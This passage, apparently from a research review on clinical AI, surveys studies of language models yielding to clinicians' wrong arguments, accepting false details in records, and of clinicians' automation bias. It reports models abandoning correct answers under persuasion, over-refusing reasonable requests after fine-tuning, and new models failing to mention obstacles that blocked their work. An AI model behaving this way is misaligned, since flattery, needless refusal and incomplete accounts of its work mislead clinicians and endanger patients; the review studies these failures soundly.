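A supporting argument had far more effect than professional authority. For each wrong option, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a justification arguing that it was correct, then presented this as a physician's view. GPT-4o abandoned 1.2% of its correct answers when a physician merely disagreed and 31.2% when the physician offered the fabricated argument. Adding professional authority raised this to 38.7%. Valid arguments were even more effective, and GPT-4o corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers when given them. These figures are for GPT-4o alone, and because it also wrote the false arguments, those arguments may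 have been unusually well suited to convincing it.

The 31.2% here is far below the 97.0% that Lopez and colleagues found for the same model and a similar kind of argument. Their test used the journal's hard, open-ended cases, and the wrong diagnosis was one that experts had found difficult to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues averaged over all four wrong options of an exam question, some of them presumably easy to reject. But the plausibility of the wrong answer can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4o also yielded to 78.5% of arguments for diagnoses that Lopez and colleagues chose as beginners' errors. A hospital shouldn't read either figure as the rate at which GPT-4o gives in to doctors.

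Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 2.8% of its correct answers when told that one physician disagreed and 39.8% when told that three did, even though none of the three named an alternative. When the model was also told, in one sentence, that the current guideline supported its original answer, the 39.8% fell to zero. The model could not check the guideline, so a false claim about one could presumably keep it from correcting a wrong answer just as well.

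### False details and false statements in records

In their 2025 test, the Mount Sinai researchers gave six models 300 cases, each containing a made-up test, sign or illness. All six models were released before August 2025. Medical Economics (2025) reports that the models accepted the false detail in as many as 83% of cases when the prompt contained no safeguard.

Their 2026 test, which included false recommendations in discharge notes, also used written cases and health myths from Reddit. Mount Sinai reports that it covered nine models and more than a million prompts, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Reuters also reports 20 models. All of the models predate February 2026.

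According to HealthExec, the researchers presented each false claim once in neutral wording and ten more times with a named logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports that most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim, and that only appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made acceptance more likely overall. Models seem to treat clumsy persuasion as a warning sign, but a discharge note contains no such persuasion, and its false recommendations are written in the same plain, confident style as true ones. This is a problem for tools that summarise charts, because nearly all the false statements they process will be in that style.

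Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, with exceptions. According to a commentary published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models tuned for medicine did worse. But GPT-4o also lost the most accuracy to misleading clinicians in the test by Lopez and colleagues. Resisting a false line in a document and resisting a mistaken colleague look like separate abilities, which fits the distinction between credulity and sycophancy. A hospital that chose its model on the discharge-note results alone could end up with one of the worst performers when doctors state their own diagnosis.

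*When helpfulness backfires*, a 2025 study of illogical drug requests, tested five language models on 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. Each request asked for text that treated the two names as different medicines. For example, a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (July 2024) complied with all 50 requests. Llama 3 8B (April 2024) complied with 47, and the larger Llama 3 70B refused more often but still less than half the time. In earlier work, all five models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly.

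That makes these requests a cleaner test of failure to object than the invented illnesses are. A model's only reason to doubt an invented illness is that it is unfamiliar, and a real but very rare disease might look equally unfamiliar.

### What counts as acceptance

These tests report figures from a few per cent to 100%, partly because they count different things.

| Test | Bad input | What counts as acceptance |
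|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues, diagnoses | A clinician's list that lacks the right diagnosis | The model's list lacks it too, more often than when the model works alone |
| Lopez and colleagues, next steps | Harmful steps in the clinician's plan | The step appears in the model's plan |
| Zhu and colleagues | A wrong answer from a clinician | The model switches to that answer |
| Mount Sinai, 2025 | A made-up test, sign or illness | The answer elaborates on it |
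| Mount Sinai, 2026 | A false recommendation or health claim | The model accepts the claim |
| *When helpfulness backfires* | A request with a false premise | The model writes the text |

In the tests of clinicians' reasoning, a model passes if it keeps the bad input out of its answer, even if it doesn't mention the problem. If a doctor's plan includes a dangerous scan and the model's plan omits it without comment, Lopez and colleagues would score that as a success. But the doctor might not notice the omission, or might take it for an oversight and order the scan anyway. *When helpfulness backfires* comes closer to what a clinician needs, because it records whether a refusal gives the correct reason. The 2026 Mount Sinai test also recorded whether the model pointed out the faulty reasoning.

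Most of the tests also do not measure false alarms. Every prompt in the 2026 Mount Sinai test contained misinformation, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. Lopez and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues come closer to measuring false alarms, because they also tested good advice from clinicians.

A simple count also gives every error the same weight. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models, all released before October 2026, 100 orthodontic questions. Of these, 45 mentioned something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on it was an error. They argue that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol shouldn't count equally, because a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. It is better to grade errors by severity, as Lopez and colleagues did with next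 steps.

Researchers wrote most of the bad input, apart from the Reddit myths and the 25 assessments in which real clinicians had missed the diagnosis. They also chose how often it occurred. The results therefore show how a model responds to a particular kind of fault, and a hospital would need its own records to learn how common such faults are. Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones, because an invented disease does not exist outside the test, whereas a weight of 44 kg is plausible even when it belongs to someone else.

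### Remedies in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to put a statement of doubt, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's text. Lopez and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They also tried telling the models that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, and doing both at once.

When given misleading reasoning along with the statement of doubt, all three models included the right diagnosis at least about as often as they did alone. They also kept the benefit of expert reasoning. Across the new prompts, the share of moderately harmful steps that models repeated in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2% on average. The prompts worked less well on the most dangerous steps. GPT-5 had repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and with the new prompts it repeated between 37.0% and 51.9%.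 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash also ranked the right diagnosis first barely more often than before, which matters if a busy doctor reads only the top of the list.

Lopez and colleagues recommend interfaces that ask clinicians to flag their uncertainty and pass it on to the model. But a doctor who is certain of acid reflux would flag nothing, and that doctor most needs the model to object. Their results support a simpler design. A tool could add the statement of uncertainty to every request, provided it told doctors so, since the statement did no harm when placed before expert reasoning. This should be tested first, because Zhu and colleagues found that a model can discount good advice too heavily when the adviser is junior. GPT-4o scored 3.2 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5 4.2 points lower, with a correct answer from a medical student than with no opinion at all. The student in that test gave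 no reasoning for the model to assess, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

General warnings have a more modest effect. In the 2025 Mount Sinai test, one line saying that the information might be inaccurate cut errors nearly in half. Another Mount Sinai-led study, published in September 2026, gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions with and without a brief safety reminder. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 models made fewer potentially harmful choices with the reminder. The overall rate fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, so about six in ten of the harmful choices remained.

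More specific hints work better. In *When helpfulness backfires*, telling GPT-4o that it was allowed to refuse raised its refusals from 0 to 31 of 50. Also telling it to recall the facts about the two drug names raised refusals to 47, all with the correct explanation. But the designer of a clinical tool can't write a hint about the relevant fact without knowing in advance what the doctor will get wrong.

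### Remedies in the model and the system

A retrained model needs no such hint when it is used. The same researchers trained GPT-4o mini on 300 illogical requests paired with suitable refusals. It then refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, which were not in its training set, and gave the correct reason in 79. Before training, it had refused 12. However, it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 12 after the same training. The researchers regard this as a fair balance, since the models explained why they had refused. Twenty requests are too few for a firm rate, but if a tool refused a quarter of the 980 good orders on the previous section's invented ward, clinicians would face 245 false alarms.

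Some models did better when allowed to reason for longer. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points after it was shown misleading reasoning, instead of 10.4, and its accuracy on the case alone rose from 75.5% to as much as 82.5%. Qwen3 improved in a similar way, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent trend. Longer reasoning takes more time and money, and it also made GPT-5 accept fewer valid corrections, 26.3% instead of 86.4%. Lopez and colleagues suggest that doctors treat such a model as a second opinion rather than debate with it.

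Another option is to have a separate model make the final judgement after the conversation. Zuo, Wan and Wang, in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (June 2026), simulated patients who had settled on a wrong diagnosis and described their symptoms accordingly. The six models tested were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024. On 1,273 exam cases, they were 7 to 39 points less accurate with these patients than with unbiased ones, and changing the prompt helped little. When a reasoning model, o1-mini (September 2024), read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models.

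Some of that gain may reflect o1-mini's greater skill at diagnosis. The second model also read the same slanted conversation. A stricter separation would give it the patient's record without the opinions. Lopez and colleagues recommend something close to this for conformist models, where the doctor enters a view only after the model has given its own.

The last remedy is a majority vote. The tool asks the model the same question many times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The first two rows of the earlier table show the share of harmful steps before and after a vote over 20 runs. Potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and 10 of the 21 settings no longer repeated any. The vote helped much less with models that consistently repeat harmful steps. GPT-4o still kept 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps, and Llama 3.3 kept 33.3%.

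The vote also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps that experts had supplied, and kept 73.1%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which steps are lost, since losing a redundant blood test is harmless but losing the one scan that would have revealed the disease is not. Twenty runs also cost about twenty times as much as one.

A majority vote also discards objections that appear in only a minority of runs, which is a drawback in a tool that is supposed to object. If an objection to the child's weight of 44 kg appeared in 6 of 20 runs, the vote would drop it. Designers could instead show any objection that appears in more than one or two runs. That would catch more bad input but produce more false alarms, much like lowering the threshold in signal detection.

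### Newer models and unmentioned obstacles

All the clinical tests above were published before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, and the older tests used models that few hospitals would now choose. The late-2025 models had lower losses in the test by Lopez and colleagues, which suggests that newer models resist misleading reasoning better than GPT-4o did. However, Claude Sonnet 5's response to three disagreeing physicians shows that the trend isn't uniform.

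*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a related weakness. In two of OpenAI's own tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

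These were not clinical tasks, but a similar failure could happen in clinical work. If a model can't open a patient's allergy list, it might write the treatment plan without mentioning that it never checked for allergies. As with the separate weight check proposed earlier, the software around the model could report the problem, because it can detect which files failed to open.

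## Experiments: do clinicians notice when an aid is wrong or silent?

Testing a model alone doesn't show how clinicians respond when it gives a wrong answer or fails to warn them. To study this, researchers give clinicians cases with known errors and an aid whose mistakes the researchers control or at least record. Comparing the results with unaided performance is important because a clinician who misses an error when the aid is silent might also have missed it without the aid.

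### A missing alert in a prescribing simulator

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) ran the experiment closest to a failure to object, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case gave a short history and a list of medicines to order. One medicine on every list was unsafe for that patient, so the order was bad input, and the history gave the software reason to object. A clinical pharmacist rated one of these nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

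Each student worked through three cases under each of three conditions. In one, the software alerted them only to the unsafe medicine. In another, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. In the third, there was no alert software, and the students knew this. Lyell and colleagues told the students that alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

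| | No alert software | Correct alert | Missing alert plus a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The paper states the main result as 28.7% more missed errors when the alert was missing, but this is a difference in percentage points. Students missed 49.1% of errors on their own and 77.8% with the alert missing, more than one and a half times as many. Correct alerts had a larger effect, cutting misses by 40.8 points.

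By a rough estimate from these figures, an alert system must flag more than about 41% of errors to do more good than harm. At that level, users who miss 8.3% of the flagged errors and 77.8% of the rest would miss 49.1% overall, the same as with no system. On the invented ward from the theory section, the quiet model flags 30% of bad orders, and its users would miss 57%, more than with no model. The talkative model flags 80%, and its users would miss 22%. The estimate assumes that people rely on the software equally however many errors it flags, which is doubtful. In the laboratory work on alarms, people who knew that an alarm missed many failures checked more for themselves.

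A second difficulty is that every missing alert came with a false one. Students who had just dealt with the false alert may have felt that the problem was solved and stopped looking, or an obviously false alert may have made some of them more suspicious of the software. The design can't separate these effects from the effect of silence, so the 28.7 points don't measure silence alone.

The false alert seems to have steered the students' checking. In a third of the cases, the system interrupted students while they had the drug reference open, so those who were not interrupted had presumably never opened it. Without alert software, 36 of 120 students were not interrupted. With the faulty alerts, the number fell to 4, probably because each alert contained a link to the reference. Nearly all the students in that condition therefore seem to have looked something up, yet 79.3% of those interrupted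 still missed the unsafe medicine. Many may have looked up only the medicine that the alert named. Lyell and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed the automation, an effect they call "looking but not seeing". Recording whether clinicians opened a source therefore doesn't show whether they took it in.

Neither interruptions nor case complexity made much difference. When the alert was missing, students missed 79.2% of errors in simple cases and 75.0% in complex ones, which had eight medicines instead of three and nearly three times as much information. The complex cases may not have been hard enough to show an effect, since students without software missed about the same share of errors in both (45.8% and 48.3%). The interruption was a single dose calculation, and the half-finished order was still on the screen afterwards,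 so students could see where they had stopped. These results are weak evidence against the AHRQ brief's claim that automation bias grows with workload, and they could be quite different on a ward where clinicians have several urgent jobs at once.

The students were also beginners. Most rated their own knowledge of medicines as fair, and fewer than 6% had had training in electronic prescribing. Experienced prescribers would catch more errors without help, so they would miss more of the errors they could have caught if they left the checking to software, but they may also be less inclined to do so. The radiology experiments are better evidence on that point because they tested practising specialists.

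### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection software places marks, called prompts, on areas of a medical image that may show cancer. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined one such product in British breast screening. The product, from a much earlier generation than today's image-reading models, placed an average of about two prompts on each woman's images. Most prompts were false, so readers may have learned more from the absence of a prompt than from its presence.

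Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty professional film readers viewed the cases with the software's prompts and decided which women to recall for further tests. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers gave the same images to 19 other readers without prompts, to see whether the cases were just hard.

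| What the software did with the cancer | Missed by readers without prompts | Missed by readers with prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 34% | 47% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 54% | 79% |

The cases were hard, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. But when Alberdi and colleagues excluded those six, readers with prompts still missed 67% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 46% for readers without them.

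They offer two explanations. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when they saw no prompts, or they may have noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software did not prompt them. In the second case, more searching would not help, because the reader has already seen the problem and has treated the lack of a prompt as a diagnosis, which the software was not designed to give.

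Missing prompts may explain only part of the gap. Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the groups at random. The readers with prompts did worse even on the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant, and they recalled slightly fewer healthy women. If these readers were generally more reluctant to recall women, missing prompts might account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers.

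The readers with prompts had all used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. The earlier trial, with 50 readers, had found no significant effect of the prompts on average. A hospital that evaluates a tool only by overall accuracy may miss harm in the cases where the tool fails, because benefits in other cases can offset it in the average.

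Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their eight readers noted what they saw on each mammogram before opening the prompts. They recalled 58% of the women with cancer whose images had at least one prompt and 7% of those whose images had none. Gilbert and colleagues argue that missing prompts did not mislead the readers, because the readers recalled 29 women whose cancers had no prompt in the right place. But the readers did not recall another 164 women with such cancers. Missing prompts may have misled them in some of these cases, or there may have been little to see, since doctors diagnosed most of these cancers only years after the images were taken. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show how many of these women the readers would have recalled unaided.

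Bad input may be much rarer than cancer was in these sets, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. When targets were rare, some people stopped searching sooner, and people also wanted more evidence before reporting one.

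Kunar trained university students to recognise cancers on mammograms and showed them 1,000 images per session, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and marked nothing for the other 20. Participants missed cancers most often when there was no prompt, although Kunar had warned them that prompts would sometimes be missing. Kunar and Watson (2023) later found, in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, that only a more strongly worded warning reduced this over-reliance. In earlier experiments, Kunar's group had compared prompting with no prompting at all and found that correct prompts helped, but misplaced or missing ones greatly increased misses. Kunar also describes work by Drew and colleagues, who found that a wrong prompt did more damage when targets were rare.

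Radiologists read mammograms far better than students with a few minutes' training, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to radiologists. If the direction does, experiments with an error in every second case overstate how watchful clinicians would be on a ward where one order in fifty has an error.

### A false "normal" on chest X-rays

An aid that finds nothing on a mammogram may leave it unmarked. Some newer aids label an image normal, which gives radiologists a stronger reason to stop looking. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions spread over many months. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing real AI programs, but the researchers had written the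 results themselves. The results were wrong for 12 of the 90 patients, including four with cancer whose X-rays the supposed AI labeled normal.

Without AI, the radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of those four cancers. When the AI wrongly reported "normal", they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the session. They nearly always caught these cancers on their own, so a wrong all-clear can cause harm even in cases that aren't difficult. In eight healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal, the rate of unnecessary requests for a follow-up scan rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

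The radiologists missed 33.0% of the four cancers in the session where they believed the patient's file would keep the AI's result, and 26.7% in the session where they believed the result would be deleted. That difference could be due to chance, but the matching difference in unnecessary scans was statistically significant. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI if there will be a record of the disagreement. In the session with the fewest missed cancers, the AI also drew a box around any area it flagged as suspicious. That session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

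In this small pilot, Bernstein and colleagues analysed results from five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had guessed the study's purpose, so each figure for missed cancers comes from 20 readings. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%, but even the lower end is well above 2.7%. Each radiologist also served as their own comparison, which removes the main weakness of the mammography study.

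Experience gives clinicians some protection against an aid's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

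Some aids mislead people less often. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases. The rate may be lower because a heart tracing is easier to check than a mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that users defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. This supports showing the calculation beside a dose so that clinicians can check it.

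### Wrong diagnoses from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial with a language model. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI.

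Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored their lists of diagnoses, use of evidence and next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half the vignettes in the second group had faulty advice. If physicians in that group did as well as the first group on the other half, the adjusted loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. Faulty advice therefore lowered scores even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

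The trial also had no group without AI advice, so the 14 points combine two effects. Physicians given a wrong diagnosis lose the help that a right one would have provided, and the wrong one may also lead them away from an answer they would have reached alone. Only the second effect is harm compared with having no aid. In the prescribing experiment, faulty alerts raised missed errors by 69.5 points compared with correct alerts. Of those points, 40.8 came from losing the help of correct alerts, and 28.7 were errors that the students would have caught without the software. If the proportions were similar for diagnosis, less than half of the loss in the Pakistani trial would be harm of this kind, but that is a guess, since the tasks have little in common.

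In a Spanish experiment from September 2026, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o and its smaller version listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only about half of them, chosen at random, so this experiment does have an unaided comparison. The researchers planted no errors and studied the mistakes the assistant made by itself.

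When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations with the suggestions displayed and 38.8% with them hidden. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance, but with so few doctors it could be chance (p = 0.09). Doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion, so counting only agreement with wrong advice would have wrongly attributed all of the 55.8% to the AI. This overlap also matters for the theory of second checkers, whose figures depend on the doctor and the model erring independently.

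Overall, the assistant helped. After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult and the unaided doctors could not consult any references, both of which favour the assistant. One of the paper's authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

Both trials used GPT-4o. Current models make fewer diagnostic mistakes, so fewer wrong answers reach clinicians, but automation complacency could lead clinicians to catch a smaller share of them.

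### Whether wrong advice from a colleague does the same harm

A commentary titled *Trust, Scrutiny, or Collaboration?* replies that wrong advice from a human does the same harm. If so, Qazi and colleagues may have measured how doctors respond to bad advice from any source, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the effect. Their trial can't show whether this is true because nobody in it received advice from a colleague.

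Some evidence supports the commentary. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review on Alzheimer's disease, describes an experiment in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject wrong ones. The review attributes this to people favouring information that confirms a suggested diagnosis, which could also apply when the suggestion comes from a person. Bernstein's radiologists were reluctant to contradict a result on file, much as few junior doctors like to overrule a consultant's written opinion.

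AI could plausibly be worse, because a colleague who is unsure may hesitate or say so, while a language model can write a wrong diagnosis in the same assured style as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion* raises this concern but found no study that tested it directly. A fair test would give two groups of doctors identically worded wrong advice, tell one group that it came from a colleague and the other that it came from a model, and give a third group no advice.

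Even if the two turned out equal, designers would still have a problem to solve. A mistaken colleague misleads the people who ask them, whereas a model that accepts pounds as kilograms can mislead clinicians in every hospital that uses it. The reply also concerns wrong advice, while much of the harm in the prescribing experiment occurred when an alert failed to appear. A pharmacist who checks an order and passes it can reassure a doctor in the same way, but the doctor can ask what the pharmacist checked, which most software doesn't allow.

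### Faulty drafts and notes

Clinicians increasingly review text that a model has written for them to sign or send. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested such review with replies to patients' messages. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes their simulation, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it.

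epocrates, a medical information service, reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without changing a word, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately correct the errors. If both ranges describe the four drafts one by one, between four and eight doctors edited a faulty draft and still left the error in it. So the amount of editing, which is easy for software to record, is a poor measure of how well clinicians check. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

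The simulation did not include doctors writing replies from scratch, who would also have made some errors. It may also overstate how often doctors send drafts untouched. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. But the simulation suggests that editing a draft does not necessarily mean catching its errors.

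Research in 2026 has concentrated on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one failure that AI models upheld in a strict review. A physician on the research team, who did not know the models' verdicts, upheld 20 of a sample of 21 failures. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes could count as faulty. No clinician signed these notes, so the study measures how many errors reach the person who signs, but not how many that person would catch.

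Other evidence suggests that review catches many errors in some settings. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, speech recognition tends to produce visible nonsense, while a language model's mistakes read smoothly. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them on a form that asked about omissions, inventions and other faults. Fox and colleagues cite the pilot's finding of accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes, and found omissions in 15.4% of the notes in their own study. Evidently, doctors who have just seen the patient and are asked what is missing can report omissions at about the same rate as an outside audit. But the two studies covered different notes, so this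 doesn't show that the doctors found every omission, and the doctors in the pilot rated fewer than one note in twenty.

An omission in a note is another kind of silence, since there is no wrong sentence for a clinician to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that models used to check notes are bad at detecting omissions. The researchers took accurate notes and either removed a fact or added or altered one. Eight designs of AI checker then scored the intact and flawed versions. The checkers ranked the flawed version lower 79% to 94% of the time when it had a false or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would achieve 50%.

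Detection improved when the checker first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. People may not share this weakness to the same degree. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Still, a list of specific facts also gives a human reader something to check. A doctor may answer "Is the child's weight right for a six-year-old?" better than "Is anything wrong with this order?"

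### Errors in the output and errors in the input

In most of these experiments, the aid's output was wrong but the case information was correct. The X-ray showed the tumour or the vignette described the real disease, so a clinician who compared the advice with the case had a fair chance of finding the conflict. When a model has accepted bad input, the error is in the case information itself, so the same comparison makes the wrong advice seem correct.

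The miss rates above therefore can't serve as estimates for bad input, where the rates could be higher or lower depending on the kind of input. A wrong weight may be easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis when the child is in the room. A false line in an old discharge note is probably harder to catch, because the doctor has nothing to compare it with. The doctor's own mistaken diagnosis is likely to be the hardest. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, many physicians who received a planted error would presumably have reached a different answer alone, so they could notice the disagreement. When an aid wrongly confirms the doctor's diagnosis, there is no disagreement to notice, and none of the experiments in this section was designed to test that case.

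Two of these experiments partly test whether clinicians notice when an aid should have objected. In the prescribing simulator, the software failed to object to an unsafe order in its input. But the researchers supplied the order, so the students had no stake in it, and the drug reference contained the correct answer. The students also knew that the software was supposed to raise alerts, so its silence had a clearer meaning than a language model's does. In the Spanish consultations, the assistant heard only what the doctor and patient said, so it also lacked the answer to any question the doctor forgot to ask. That could be one reason the doctor and the assistant so often made the same mistake.

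*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested whether two AI scribes carried errors in their input into the notes. Medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English in which the interpreter made 20 deliberate mistakes. The study did not test whether clinicians reviewing the notes would spot the mistakes, and neither did the tests in the previous section.

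One kind of study measures the share of bad input that a model accepts, and the other measures the share of wrong output that clinicians accept. Multiplying the two shares would probably underestimate how often an error gets past both, because the bad input that a model accepts is likely to be plausible, and clinicians also miss plausible errors.

In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could give doctors a long series of paediatric charts, a few of which contain a weight in pounds labelled as kilograms. Some doctors would work out the doses alone, some would receive a model's dose with no comment, and some would receive the dose with a query about the weight. Researchers would record whether each doctor questions the weight before signing. Comparing the first two groups would show how much less often doctors question a wrong weight when the model gives a dose without objecting, and comparing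 the last two would show how much more often they question it when the dose comes with a query.

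## Experiments on explanations and stated confidence

Most of the aids in the previous section gave an answer or an alert with little explanation. Many designers hope that clinicians will notice wrong answers more often if they can see an explanation or the model's confidence. Researchers have tested this with written reasoning, marked images, confidence scores and cited sources.

### The case for explanations and the case against

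Supporters say that an explanation gives clinicians something to check. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* argues that clinicians who understand how a model reached a recommendation can evaluate it and identify possible biases. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic open to review for the same reason.

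*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors. Such a model could be accurate in one hospital and fail in another where priests visit at a different stage. But people usually find such flaws while examining a model at leisure rather than while treating a patient.

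Opponents reply that an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors. The model may also have composed its explanation to fit the answer, so a doctor who approves of the reasoning may not be judging how the model reached that answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, which give the reasons that actually drive the answer, and finds that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones.

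Explanations that help clinicians check advice should lead them to follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often, while explanations that only persuade should lead them to follow both more often. Researchers can distinguish these effects only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in its experiment was correct.

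### Three ways to present a diagnosis

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of written explanations. In late 2025, a group of 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from options.

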